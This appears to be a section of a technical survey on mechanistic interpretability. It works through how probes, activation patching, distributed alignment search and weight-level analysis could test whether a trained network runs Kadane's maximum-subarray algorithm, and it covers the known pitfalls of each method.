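A probe may decode a value that the network doesn't use. For example, the exact three-unit network could be given a fourth unit that copies s(t) but has no outgoing connections. The copy couldn't affect the answer, but a probe that reads only the copy would do as well as one that reads s(t) itself. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations are unused copies.

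The standard test is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of the hidden state from the source run into the base run at the matching step, and lets the base run continue. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its answer with the network's. Copying is easier than writing in a number because the researcher only needs to know which part of the hidden state encodes the current sum, not how it encodes a value such as 5.

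### Swapping only the current sum

The base array is the running example, which has a current sum of -2 and a best sum of 1 after three entries. One source array begins [2, 3, 0] and has a current sum of 5 after three entries. Another begins [-7, -6, -5] and has a current sum of -5. Each swap replaces the base's current sum after step 3 with the source's and leaves the best sum at 1.

| t | x(t) | c(t), no swap | c(t), with 5 swapped in | c(t), with -5 swapped in |
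|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | -3 | -2 | 5 | -5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | -1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 8 | -5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Answer | | 6 | 11 | 6 |

The first swap should change the answer from 6 to 11. The second should leave it at 6, because Kadane's rule discards every negative sum and restarts at the fourth entry either way. (If the network returns endpoints, as in the CLRS benchmark, the first swap should move them from 4 and 7 to 2 and 7, since the current run began at entry 2 and no longer restarts.)

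The second test alone can't show that the network uses the decoded sum, because a network that never uses it also answers 6. The first test alone can mislead too, because the swap might raise the answer in proportion to the sum. The first swap raises the current sum by 7 and the answer by 5, so adding 5/7 to the answer for each extra unit of the sum would give 11, as required. The second swap lowers the sum by 3, so the same rule would give about 3.9 instead of 6.

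Swapping in a range of sums is even better. For a swapped-in sum s, the answer should be 6 + max(0, s), so it stays at 6 when s is negative and rises one for one with s above zero. A bend at exactly zero would be hard to explain without something like the restart rule, although a network that stores max(0, c(t)) would also produce it.

The best sum has to be tested separately, with two swaps. An array that begins [8, -3, -4] has a best sum of 8 after three entries, and copying only that value should change the answer to 8. Copying only the best sum of 5 from an array that begins [2, 3, 0] should leave the answer at 6.

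Each swap should move only one variable. If the researcher copies the entire hidden state of a recurrent network after step 3, the rest of the run is identical to a run on [2, 3, 0, 4, -1, 2, 1, -5, 4]. The right answer for that array is 11, so every accurate network passes, whatever its method.

### Causal abstraction and its score

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. The definition needs a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's. For every input x and every permitted intervention i,

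τ(network run on x, changed by i) = algorithm run on τ(x), changed by τ(i).

Changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues introduced this test for neural networks in 2021 with an example about adding three numbers. If part of a network holds the sum of the first two, copying that part's values from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They then tested two networks trained on a difficult logical inference task. A transformer with 88% accuracy partly matched the algorithm that generated the correct labels, while a recurrent network with 46% accuracy did not match it at all.

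Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two answers agree. For N inputs and one source per swap,

accuracy = (1/N²) × Σ over all bases b and sources s of [network's answer = algorithm's answer],

where the bracket is 1 if the answers agree after the swap and 0 otherwise. In practice the researcher samples pairs instead of trying all N².

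This score needs a baseline as much as a probe's accuracy does. Suppose the base is the running example and the sources are arrays of random numbers drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero. The current sum after three entries is negative in 20 of 64 cases, or 31%. Those swaps should leave the answer at 6, so a network that never uses the sum would still score 31%. It is safer to report two scores, one for swaps that should change the answer and one for swaps that shouldn't.

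### Finding a value that many units share

A network need not store the current sum in a single unit. Suppose one unit holds u = b + c and another holds v = b - c, where b is the best sum and c is the current sum. After three entries, the running example has u = -1 and v = 3, while the source that begins [2, 3, 0] has u = 10 and v = 0. Copying only u from the source into the running example produces a current sum of 3.5 and a best sum of 6.5, and the final answer is 9.5. Copying only v sets both sums to -0.5, and the answer stays at 6. A researcher who swapped one unit at a time would never see 11, the answer expected from copying the source's current sum, and might conclude that the network doesn't use the current sum.

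The right swap copies the combination u - v, which is twice the current sum, and keeps u + v, which is twice the best sum. This amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees before swapping. Real hidden states have many more dimensions, and nobody knows the right angle in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed a way to find it, which they called distributed alignment search. It replaces the base run's hidden state with

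h(new) = Q⁻¹[(I - D) Q h(base) + D Q h(source)].

Q rotates the hidden state to new axes. D selects the coordinates that belong to the variable, I - D keeps the other coordinates from the base, and Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. The researcher works out the algorithm's answer for each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts Q until the network gives those answers after the swaps, while the network's weights stay frozen.

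Their main experiment used a task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is yes if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. Thus (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both get a yes, while (A, B, C, C) gets a no. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network that solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. They also tried two other algorithms that give the same answers but have only one intermediate value. With 16 units per layer and eight rotated coordinates per variable, the accuracies were:

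| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing gives about 0.50. For the natural algorithm, a search through groups of whole units reached only 0.60 in the first layer, so the rotation made a large difference. The figures are the best of three searches, measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, which inflates them somewhat. In a check on untrained networks, the search's accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

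Even a perfect score does not show what the swapped part contains. A second rotation, inside the part that held "the left pair is equal", failed to isolate the first object, scoring 0.51, so the network seems to have stored the equality and not the objects. A language model trained on word relations gave the opposite result. Swaps of "this word entails that one" were 100% accurate, but a second rotation recovered the identity of a single word with up to 98% accuracy, so the model had stored the two words and not their relation.

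The same thing could happen with Kadane's algorithm. The swapped part might hold the entries 2, 3 and 0, from which the network later computes the 5. The answer would still be 11. A researcher could try to detect this by looking for a second swap that transfers just one of the three entries.

The closest published experiment to a test of Kadane's state uses a counting task. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks on sequences of one to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger. The network then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. A simple algorithm for this task keeps one number, which goes up before the trigger and down after it. Swaps showed that recurrent networks could carry such a count. The quality of the match depended on the architecture, its size and details of the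 task, and the alignment sometimes failed.

Shallow transformers instead recomputed what they needed from the input tokens at every step. Swapping the current sum at position 3 in such a network may have no effect, because later positions can still read the original entries. A recurrent network seems the better place to look for Kadane's state, since its later steps can't reread the array.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

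The rotation Q is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that turns the hidden state into coordinates that can be swapped. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear, and some networks do store information nonlinearly. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task.

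Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, each hidden state identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the current sum, or any other quantity, and place it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the new coordinates back into a hidden state, and it can return one that makes the network produce the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's steps, while the network only produces the output.

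The theorem does not apply to the exact three-unit network, because that network breaks the second assumption. Its hidden state is the same after [1, -3] as after [-2, 1, -3], so any map from hidden states gives the same result for both inputs. A trained network with hundreds of units probably retains much more about its input, so it is probably not exempt for this reason.

The experiments by Sutter and colleagues are more troubling than the theorem, because they show that gradient descent can find such maps. With a small reversible neural network as the map, the natural algorithm for comparing pairs reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks. They also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The alignment reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, and the method also aligned the algorithm with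 the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A linear map gave more sensible results on the largest model they tested, where its accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

But the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in its training data. It had apparently learned something that worked only for particular names. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. They think researchers otherwise have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so.

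Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, since the map provides a way to control the network. But they think a match is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the network will do on new inputs, which an arbitrary map is unlikely to do. They see linear maps as a reasonable starting point, because the rest of the network can easily use linearly encoded information. They don't defend linearity as a general rule, and expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

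This seems a better criterion than linearity. For Kadane's algorithm, the researcher could fit the map on short arrays with small entries, then apply it unchanged to longer arrays and larger sums. A map that works by lookup should fail on these inputs, while one that decodes the current sum should keep working as long as the network does.

### Matches through unrelated parts of the network

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that such a map can join two unrelated directions in the hidden state, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output when the state is moved along it. The map uses the first direction to set how far to move the state along the second, so the swap makes it look as if the network computes its output from that property.

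For example, a map could join the idle copy of s(t) from the beginning of this section to m, the stored best sum. When the researcher swaps in the 5 from [2, 3, 0], the map could add 10 to m, and the network would output 11 as required. It would pass the first test even though the copy has no outgoing connections, but it would fail with different later entries. If the base is [-2, 1, -3, 1], swapping in a current sum of 5 should give 6, but adding 10 to m would still give 11.

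Sutter and colleagues found a real case in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of these sums right. A natural hypothesis is that it keeps a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible map found it. This map rotates the hidden state and then applies any invertible linear function to just two coordinates.

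They then tested whether the model needed those two dimensions. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They acknowledge that the model may have made up for the loss elsewhere, so this isn't conclusive. But the same carry information could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry.

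They also moved the hidden state around the plane of those two dimensions and recorded the model's answers. For a genuine variable, we would expect each input's hidden state to lie in a region that produces that input's output, and they found this pattern for singular and plural subjects in a different model. In the addition case, the hidden states for inputs with and without a carry all lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The direction that separated these two groups was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

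Their main theorem covers general linear maps and properties with two values, such as carry or no carry. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so rotations are safer but can still produce false matches. They recommend using more flexible maps when simple ones fail and checking each match for spurious connections. In Kadane's algorithm, the choice to extend or restart has two values, so it has the same problem. The current sum is somewhat less vulnerable because a false match would have to produce the right change for many different sums and later entries.

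An earlier dispute concerned a narrower version of this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described swaps that combine a direction that doesn't affect later layers with a dormant direction that ordinary inputs don't use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) answered that a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that don't affect later layers. The presence of such a direction is therefore not enough reason to reject a match. This defense is harder to apply to the addition case, where the objection is that the two directions are causally unrelated.

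### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

A learned swap can also change the answer too much. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared learned swaps with copying the entire hidden state at the same place, which involves no learning. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as the whole-state swap. The higher score is unlikely to mean that part of a state carries more information about the answer than the whole state does.

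They proved that when the state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping in the whole state from [2, 3, 0] raises the answer on the running example by 5. If swapping a learned part raised it by 8, swapping the rest would have to lower it by about 3.

Most of the excess came from how researchers train the map. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding a larger push towards the desired answer, even after the network gives that answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the map to produce an effect of the right size, most of the excess disappeared. This is easy with a network that outputs Kadane's sum as a number, because the target is 11 and an answer of 14 counts as an error. A network that chooses endpoints needs the comparison with the whole state, because its score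 doesn't show the size of the swap's effect.

### Swaps that create impossible states

The worked swap at the start of this section is flawed because it leaves the current sum at 5 and the best sum at 1, and the best sum can never be smaller than the current sum. Kadane's rule can handle this state, but a trained network has never encountered it and may respond unpredictably. In the example with two mixed units, the correct swap sets v = b - c to -4, although v is never negative on a real array.

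*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions commonly push hidden states away from their normal distribution. Suppose, for example, that all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. A swap that combines the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41r from the centre. The paper reports that swaps and other common interventions also shifted the hidden states of language models in this way.

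This may be harmless, for example if the later layers ignore the difference. But they also constructed a small ReLU network in which it isn't. They took an input from class B and added the average difference between class A and class B to its hidden state. The network then classified it as A, as intended. But in one of the two cases, the change came entirely from a unit that stays at zero on every natural input, so the network did not reach A by its normal mechanism. In an extension of the example, the altered state gave the expected answer in one context and a wrong one in another.

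As a partial remedy, they added a penalty to the search that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. On an artificial task, training a map with this penalty alone lowered a measure of how far the altered states were from natural ones, from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy after the swaps stayed above 99%. They stress that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating unused pathways but doesn't rule it out.

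The penalty can't repair the worked swap because no array has a current sum of 5 and a best sum of 1, so there are no natural states to average. Changing the base array fixes the problem. If the running example began [5, -9, -2] instead of [-2, 1, -3], the current sum after three entries would still be -2, but the best sum would be 5. The answer would still be 6, and swapping in a current sum of 5 would still change it to 11, but real arrays could reach the swapped state.

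## What else could produce a matching sequence of states?

Even if a linear probe decodes the right current sum after every entry, and swapping that sum changes the answer as Kadane's rule predicts, the network might not be running Kadane's algorithm. It may have memorised its training arrays, it may use a rule that only works on arrays like those in the test, or it may run a different algorithm that is also exact. A different exact algorithm is the hardest to rule out because it never gives a wrong answer.

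### Memorised arrays

Counting the possible inputs is often enough to rule out a complete lookup table. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on at most five million sequences of 100 inputs. More than 10^30 such sequences exist, so an accuracy of over 99% on new ones can't have come from a table. Short arrays are a weaker test because there are far fewer of them. There are only about 1.8 million arrays of six whole numbers from -5 to 5, and five million random training examples would include about 94% of them.

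A network can also start with something like a table and later replace it with an algorithm. Van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on streaming parity in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025). In this task, the network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd. An exact algorithm needs only two states, odd and even. At each stage of training, the researchers recorded the hidden state after every sequence and treated two sequences as sharing a state if their hidden states coincided.

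One of these networks had 100 hidden units and trained on every sequence of up to ten digits. Its states first spread out into a tree, with a separate state for each sequence. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and eventually every new digit led back to a state that already existed. At that point the network became accurate on sequences of every length Van Rossem and Saxe tested, up to 10,000 digits.

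They attribute the merging to how gradient descent reduces errors. Suppose two sequences require the same later outputs, and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other sequence's hidden state closer to the first one's also moves its output closer to the right answer. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same later outputs. Merging also required enough training data and small initial weights. Without these, networks still fitted every training sequence but did no better than chance on sequences of 100 digits.

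This suggests a test for Kadane's algorithm. The arrays [1, -3] and [-2, 1, -3] both leave it in the state (-2, 1). If a recurrent network's hidden state is the same after both arrays, and the same holds for many other such pairs, the network can't be storing each array separately. If the hidden states differ, the result is harder to interpret, because Van Rossem and Saxe's network still had far more than the two states it needed after it had become accurate at every length.

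An older approach is to count how many states a network uses as its inputs get longer. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, studied networks that check whether parentheses match, rounding their activations to a few fixed levels to count distinct states. A network with a separate memory used 76 states at every input length, while the number of states in a Neural GPU, an early parallel architecture, grew exponentially. After training on at most 20 symbols, they scored 100% and 99%, respectively, at 900 symbols. Robinson cautioned that the growth might level off on longer inputs and might not have caused the errors.

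The number of possible states in Kadane's algorithm grows with array length because longer arrays can have larger sums, so a growing count isn't a bad sign in itself. On arrays of 1s and -1s, the version that allows an empty run has 36 possible states after 10 entries and 121 after 20, while the number of possible arrays rises from 1,024 to about a million. A network that memorised arrays should therefore use far more states than the algorithm, and the gap should widen quickly as arrays get longer.

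### Rules that only suit the test arrays

A network could find the best run ending at each position but look back over only eight entries. It would match Kadane's current sums for the first eight entries of any array, then go wrong whenever the best run ending at a position was longer than eight entries. If the entries are independent and come from a continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, this happens at the 16th entry exactly half the time, so testing on such arrays would reveal the error. But if most entries are negative, Kadane's algorithm restarts often, and the network is almost always right. The test therefore needs arrays in which the best run is much longer than eight entries.

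A rule can also fail on unusual inputs because the network has only partly learned a sound method. Liu and colleagues suspected this of transformers they trained on parity. Such a transformer could count all the ones at once and then work out whether the count is odd. This method is exact if the second step works for every count, but a network that learns that step from examples may get rare counts wrong.

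They trained on sequences of 40 digits, each equally likely to be zero or one, then changed the proportion of ones but kept the length the same. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, and it was lower for counts that had been rare in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy throughout. The transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones, probably because low counts mostly occur near the start of a training sequence. Randomly shifting the positions during training improved accuracy on low counts considerably, which supports this explanation.

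Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, found a similar weakness in networks that had begun by writing out every state. The task was to keep a running total modulo n, which is the remainder after dividing the total by n. Four-layer transformers first learned to write down each intermediate total for up to 25 steps. The researchers then removed these totals from the training data one by one, until the networks had to give the final total directly.

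Many of the resulting networks were over 95% accurate on familiar inputs. Far fewer were that accurate when the researchers biased the sum of the inputs, although networks that still wrote out every step lost little or no accuracy. The networks that had stopped writing out the steps probably didn't run the same steps in successive layers either. Some succeeded with a single layer, and for a fixed number of weights, wide networks did better than deep ones. Networks with 25 layers, enough to give each step its own layer, did poorly.

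### A running total and its lowest value

A step-by-step parity algorithm doesn't need a running count of ones. Similarly, the maximum-subarray problem has an exact solution that uses a running total Kadane's algorithm doesn't need. Let R(t) be the sum of the first t entries (the prefix sum), with R(0) = 0, and let L(t) be the lowest of R(0), ..., R(t). The run from entry i + 1 to entry t has the sum R(t) - R(i), so the best run ending at t starts just after the running total was at its lowest. If empty runs are allowed, the best run's sum is R(t) - L(t).

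This difference obeys the rule for s(t), the current sum with negative values set to 0. Since L(t) = min(L(t-1), R(t)),

R(t) - L(t) = max(0, R(t) - L(t-1)) = max(0, [R(t-1) - L(t-1)] + x(t)).

Both s and R - L start at 0 and follow the same rule, so they are equal at every step. (The current sum of a non-empty run is c(t) = R(t) - L(t-1).)

| t | x(t) | R(t) | L(t) | R(t) - L(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
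| 1 | -2 | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | -1 | -2 | 1 |
| 3 | -3 | -4 | -4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | -4 | 4 |
| 5 | -1 | -1 | -4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | -4 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | -4 | 6 |
| 8 | -5 | -3 | -4 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | -4 | 5 |

A linear probe can read s from a network that stores R and L by subtracting L from R. Swapping s works too. Suppose a researcher changes R - L from 0 to 5 after the third entry and keeps R + L at -8, so R becomes -1.5 and L becomes -6.5. From then on, R - L matches Kadane's current sums after the same swap, and the answer is again 11.

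In exact arithmetic, swapping s can't reveal the extra total, because adding the same number to R and L doesn't change any later difference. The version of Kadane's algorithm that allows an empty run is therefore a causal abstraction of the prefix-sum algorithm. One could fairly say that such a network runs Kadane's algorithm and also keeps a number it doesn't need. That number is still worth looking for, because it can cause errors that Kadane's algorithm would avoid.

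One way to look for it is to check whether R can still be decoded after a restart. The arrays [4], [-2, 4] and [-9, 4] all leave Kadane's algorithm in the state (4, 4), but their totals are 4, 2 and -5. If a network stores only the current sum and the best sum, its hidden state is the same after all three, and no probe can distinguish the totals. It's important to compare arrays that share a state because R and the current sum often rise and fall together, as they do on the running example, so a probe might seem to find R in a network that doesn't store it.

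R may also be present but unused. The researcher can test for this by replacing only R with its value from another array. After three entries, R is -4 in the running example and 5 in an array that begins [2, 3, 0]. If the network uses R and L, changing R from -4 to 5 should change the answer from 6 to 15, because R - L becomes 9 and the next four entries add 6. If R is an unused copy, the answer should stay at 6.

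Long inputs provide another test, which doesn't require access to the hidden state. If the input repeats [-3, 2], R reaches -1,000 after 2,000 entries, while s is always 0 or 2. A small fault, such as a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, therefore affects the two networks differently. In the one-unit network for s, the weight multiplies s, which returns to 0 at every -3, so the values stay exactly right. In the prefix-sum network, if the weight multiplies R and L is still updated exactly, R levels off instead of continuing to fall, and after 400 entries R - L peaks at about 2.5 instead of 2.

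The same idea works without changing the array's length. In eight copies of [-5, 1], s never exceeds 1, but R ends at -32. If the training arrays contain 16 whole numbers drawn evenly from -5 to 5, fewer than one in a hundred has a total that low. The sums that Kadane's algorithm needs for arrays like this are small and common in training, so errors on them would suggest that the network is using R. A network that uses R would still pass both tests if its weights were accurate enough, so passing doesn't prove that R is absent.

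Liu and colleagues found signs that transformers learn something like this method on a closely related task. A marker moves along a line of n cells, one cell left or right at a time, and stays put if it would hit a wall. With cells numbered from 0, its position is

q(t) = min(n - 1, max(0, q(t-1) + x(t))), where x(t) is 1 or -1.

Without the right-hand wall, this is the rule for s(t). Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can compute the position for sequences of any given length. The first layer adds up all the moves so far, which it can do by giving every earlier position equal attention to get the average move, then multiplying by t. The second layer finds the last time the marker was at a wall, since only the moves after that affect its current position. With just the left wall, the running total at that moment is L(t).

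In networks trained on this task, an attention head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over earlier positions. Some heads in the last layer of a four-layer network attended strongly to the moments when the marker was at a wall and ignored everything before them. In the best training runs, two layers were enough for 100% accuracy on lines of four and nine cells. Liu and colleagues call this a preliminary look and don't claim that the networks carry out their construction. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than interventions, but a transformer trained on Kadane's problem could plausibly learn a similar method.

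### Merging blocks of entries

Another exact method merges neighbouring blocks, using the four numbers introduced earlier for each block: its total T, the best sum P starting at its first entry, the best sum S ending at its last entry, and the best sum B anywhere inside it. For the block of the first t entries, S is c(t) and B is b(t) by definition. These values don't depend on the order of merging, so the method's final result at each position contains Kadane's state.

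Kadane's algorithm is the special case that adds one entry at a time. For a block with a single entry x, all four numbers are x. Merging it onto the right of the first t - 1 entries gives

S = max(x, S1 + x) and B = max(B1, x, S1 + x),

where S1 and B1 belong to the left-hand block. These are Kadane's two rules. The left-hand block's T and P don't appear in them, which is why Kadane's algorithm can do without them.

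A parallel version lets every position merge blocks at the same time. After one round, each position has a summary of the last two entries, after two rounds the last four, and after three rounds the last eight. On the running example, S changes as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | -2 | 1 | -3 | 4 | -1 | 2 | 1 | -5 | 4 |
| After round 1 | -2 | 1 | -2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | -4 | 4 |
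| After round 2 | -2 | 1 | -2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | -2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | -2 | 1 | -2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The last row matches Kadane's current sums, so a probe applied after round 3 would find a perfect match. The earlier rows contain partial results that Kadane's algorithm never computes. After round 1, for example, position 7 holds a 3, the best sum from the last two entries alone. Finding these partial results in earlier layers is evidence of merging. The arrays should contain few restarts, because a position has the right value as soon as its block reaches back to the latest restart. Position 4 is a restart, so its value is right from the beginning under any method.

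Swaps distinguish the two orders of computation even more clearly. Suppose a researcher changes the current sum at position 3 from -2 to 5 after round 2. In Kadane's algorithm, this would change the current sums at all six later positions. In the merging network, only position 7 uses the summary from position 3 in the next round, so the current sum at position 7 becomes 11 and the sums at the other five positions stay the same. The answer at position 9 is still 6, whereas Kadane's algorithm would give 11.

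Li and colleagues used a related intervention on transformers trained to track reshuffled objects. They changed the first reshuffle in a sequence, which changed the final order. They then restored the original activations for the first k positions at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In a network that merges blocks, information about the first reshuffle moves to later positions as the blocks grow, so the researcher has to restore exponentially longer stretches at deeper layers. The trained networks showed this pattern, and in every case this test and the probes indicated the same method. Li and colleagues note that a network that uses the method must show these patterns, but that the patterns alone don't prove it uses the method.

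In some cases, only the order of the training data determined whether a network merged the reshuffles directly or first computed their parity (whether they amount to an odd or even number of two-object swaps). As sequences got longer, networks that computed parity first began to get the full order wrong while still getting parity right, whereas the other networks began to get both wrong at the same length. A researcher could similarly check whether a network's current sum and best sum start to go wrong at the same array length.

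Long inputs should be hard for a transformer that merges blocks, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer can only double the block length. The networks that Li and colleagues trained were perfect up to about the training length and then got much worse. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that an architecture that passes a state from each token to the next tracked permutations with 97% accuracy at eight times the training length, compared with under 1% for an ordinary transformer.

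But accuracy on long inputs doesn't prove that a network works step by step. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network built around a parallel scan, which merges blocks in much the same way. The network kept its error low on permutation sequences much longer than those in training. A network that fails on long inputs may still be recurrent. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence helped substantially with longer sequences, but only if the network also represented the operations and their positions suitably.

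A transformer may even learn a different method for each length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training data networks needed to learn to add numbers modulo m. For transformers, training on examples of one length helped little with other lengths and sometimes made performance on them worse. Recurrent networks shared what they learned across lengths, and networks that shared more tended to do better on sequences longer than any in training.

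The transformers also needed far more examples to learn to produce each state at the matching position. For sequences of up to 20 numbers added modulo 5, they needed about 1,700 examples when they could write out the partial sums after reading the whole input, but about two million when they had to give each partial sum as they read the corresponding number. A method that works only on arrays of 16 entries could therefore pass a check on Kadane's algorithm that uses only that length. Fitting the probe and the swaps on arrays of 16 entries, then applying them unchanged to arrays of 12 or 14, would test for this without going outside the range of lengths used in training.

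## Can the algorithm be read from the weights?

Researchers can read the algorithm from the weights of very small networks, but so far only partly from those of slightly larger ones. The tests described so far examine activations on chosen arrays, so a network could still behave differently on untested arrays. The weights are the same for every array, so if a researcher can work out from them what each unit computes, the result holds for all inputs, as does the proof for the hand-built Kadane network.

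The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of small trained networks that serve as test cases for this kind of work. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The researchers spent most of their time on recurrent networks that read n numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. The hidden state follows

h(t) = ReLU(W h(t-1) + u x(t)), starting from h(0) = 0,

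and after the last number the network computes a score for each position, V h(n). The position with the highest score is its answer. The hand-built Kadane network uses the same kind of recurrence. With d hidden units, W, u and V contain d² + d + nd parameters.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | full |
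| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

### The 10-parameter network

The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. The researchers found weights that solve this task perfectly:

a(t) = ReLU(x(t) - a(t-1) + b(t-1))

b(t) = ReLU(-x(t) + a(t-1) - b(t-1))

After the first number, a - b equals x(1). After the second, a is therefore ReLU(x(2) - x(1)) and b is ReLU(x(1) - x(2)). The score is a - b for the first position and b - a for the second, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

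The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. It has no constant terms, so the plane of possible inputs splits into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is A·x(1) - B·x(2), where A and B are positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which of A and B is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, which lie around the line x(1) = x(2), the network is always right only if A and B are equal. A and B differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gets a sliver of each of these two wedges wrong. Together the slivers take up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

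### What counts as an explanation

The Alignment Research Center treats explaining a network as deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its structure, without generalising from sample runs. It calls this a mechanistic estimate and judges the estimate's quality in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling. If the network's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random lists gives an expected squared error of p(1 - p)/N. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 lists give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications, which is very little work for a computer. To pass, the mechanistic estimate must be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so the researchers average the squared error over many versions of the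 network, made for example by adding noise to its weights. The wedge calculation easily passes because it takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

The other is surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of unexplained coincidence an explanation contains. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. For the 10-parameter network, the bill is:

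- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of A and B is larger in four wedges
- 22 bits for their near-equality in the other two, at 11 bits each, since 2¹¹ is 2,048

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation predicts the accuracy so well. The researchers count a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. That number is hard to determine, and they say only that 40 bits plausibly matches it.

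Going through the wedges one by one doesn't scale. In the 432-parameter network, each of 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps, which makes 2^160 combinations. Most of these can't occur, but the number that can occur still grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle many cases together. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and the analysis led them to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

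### Two units that keep a running maximum

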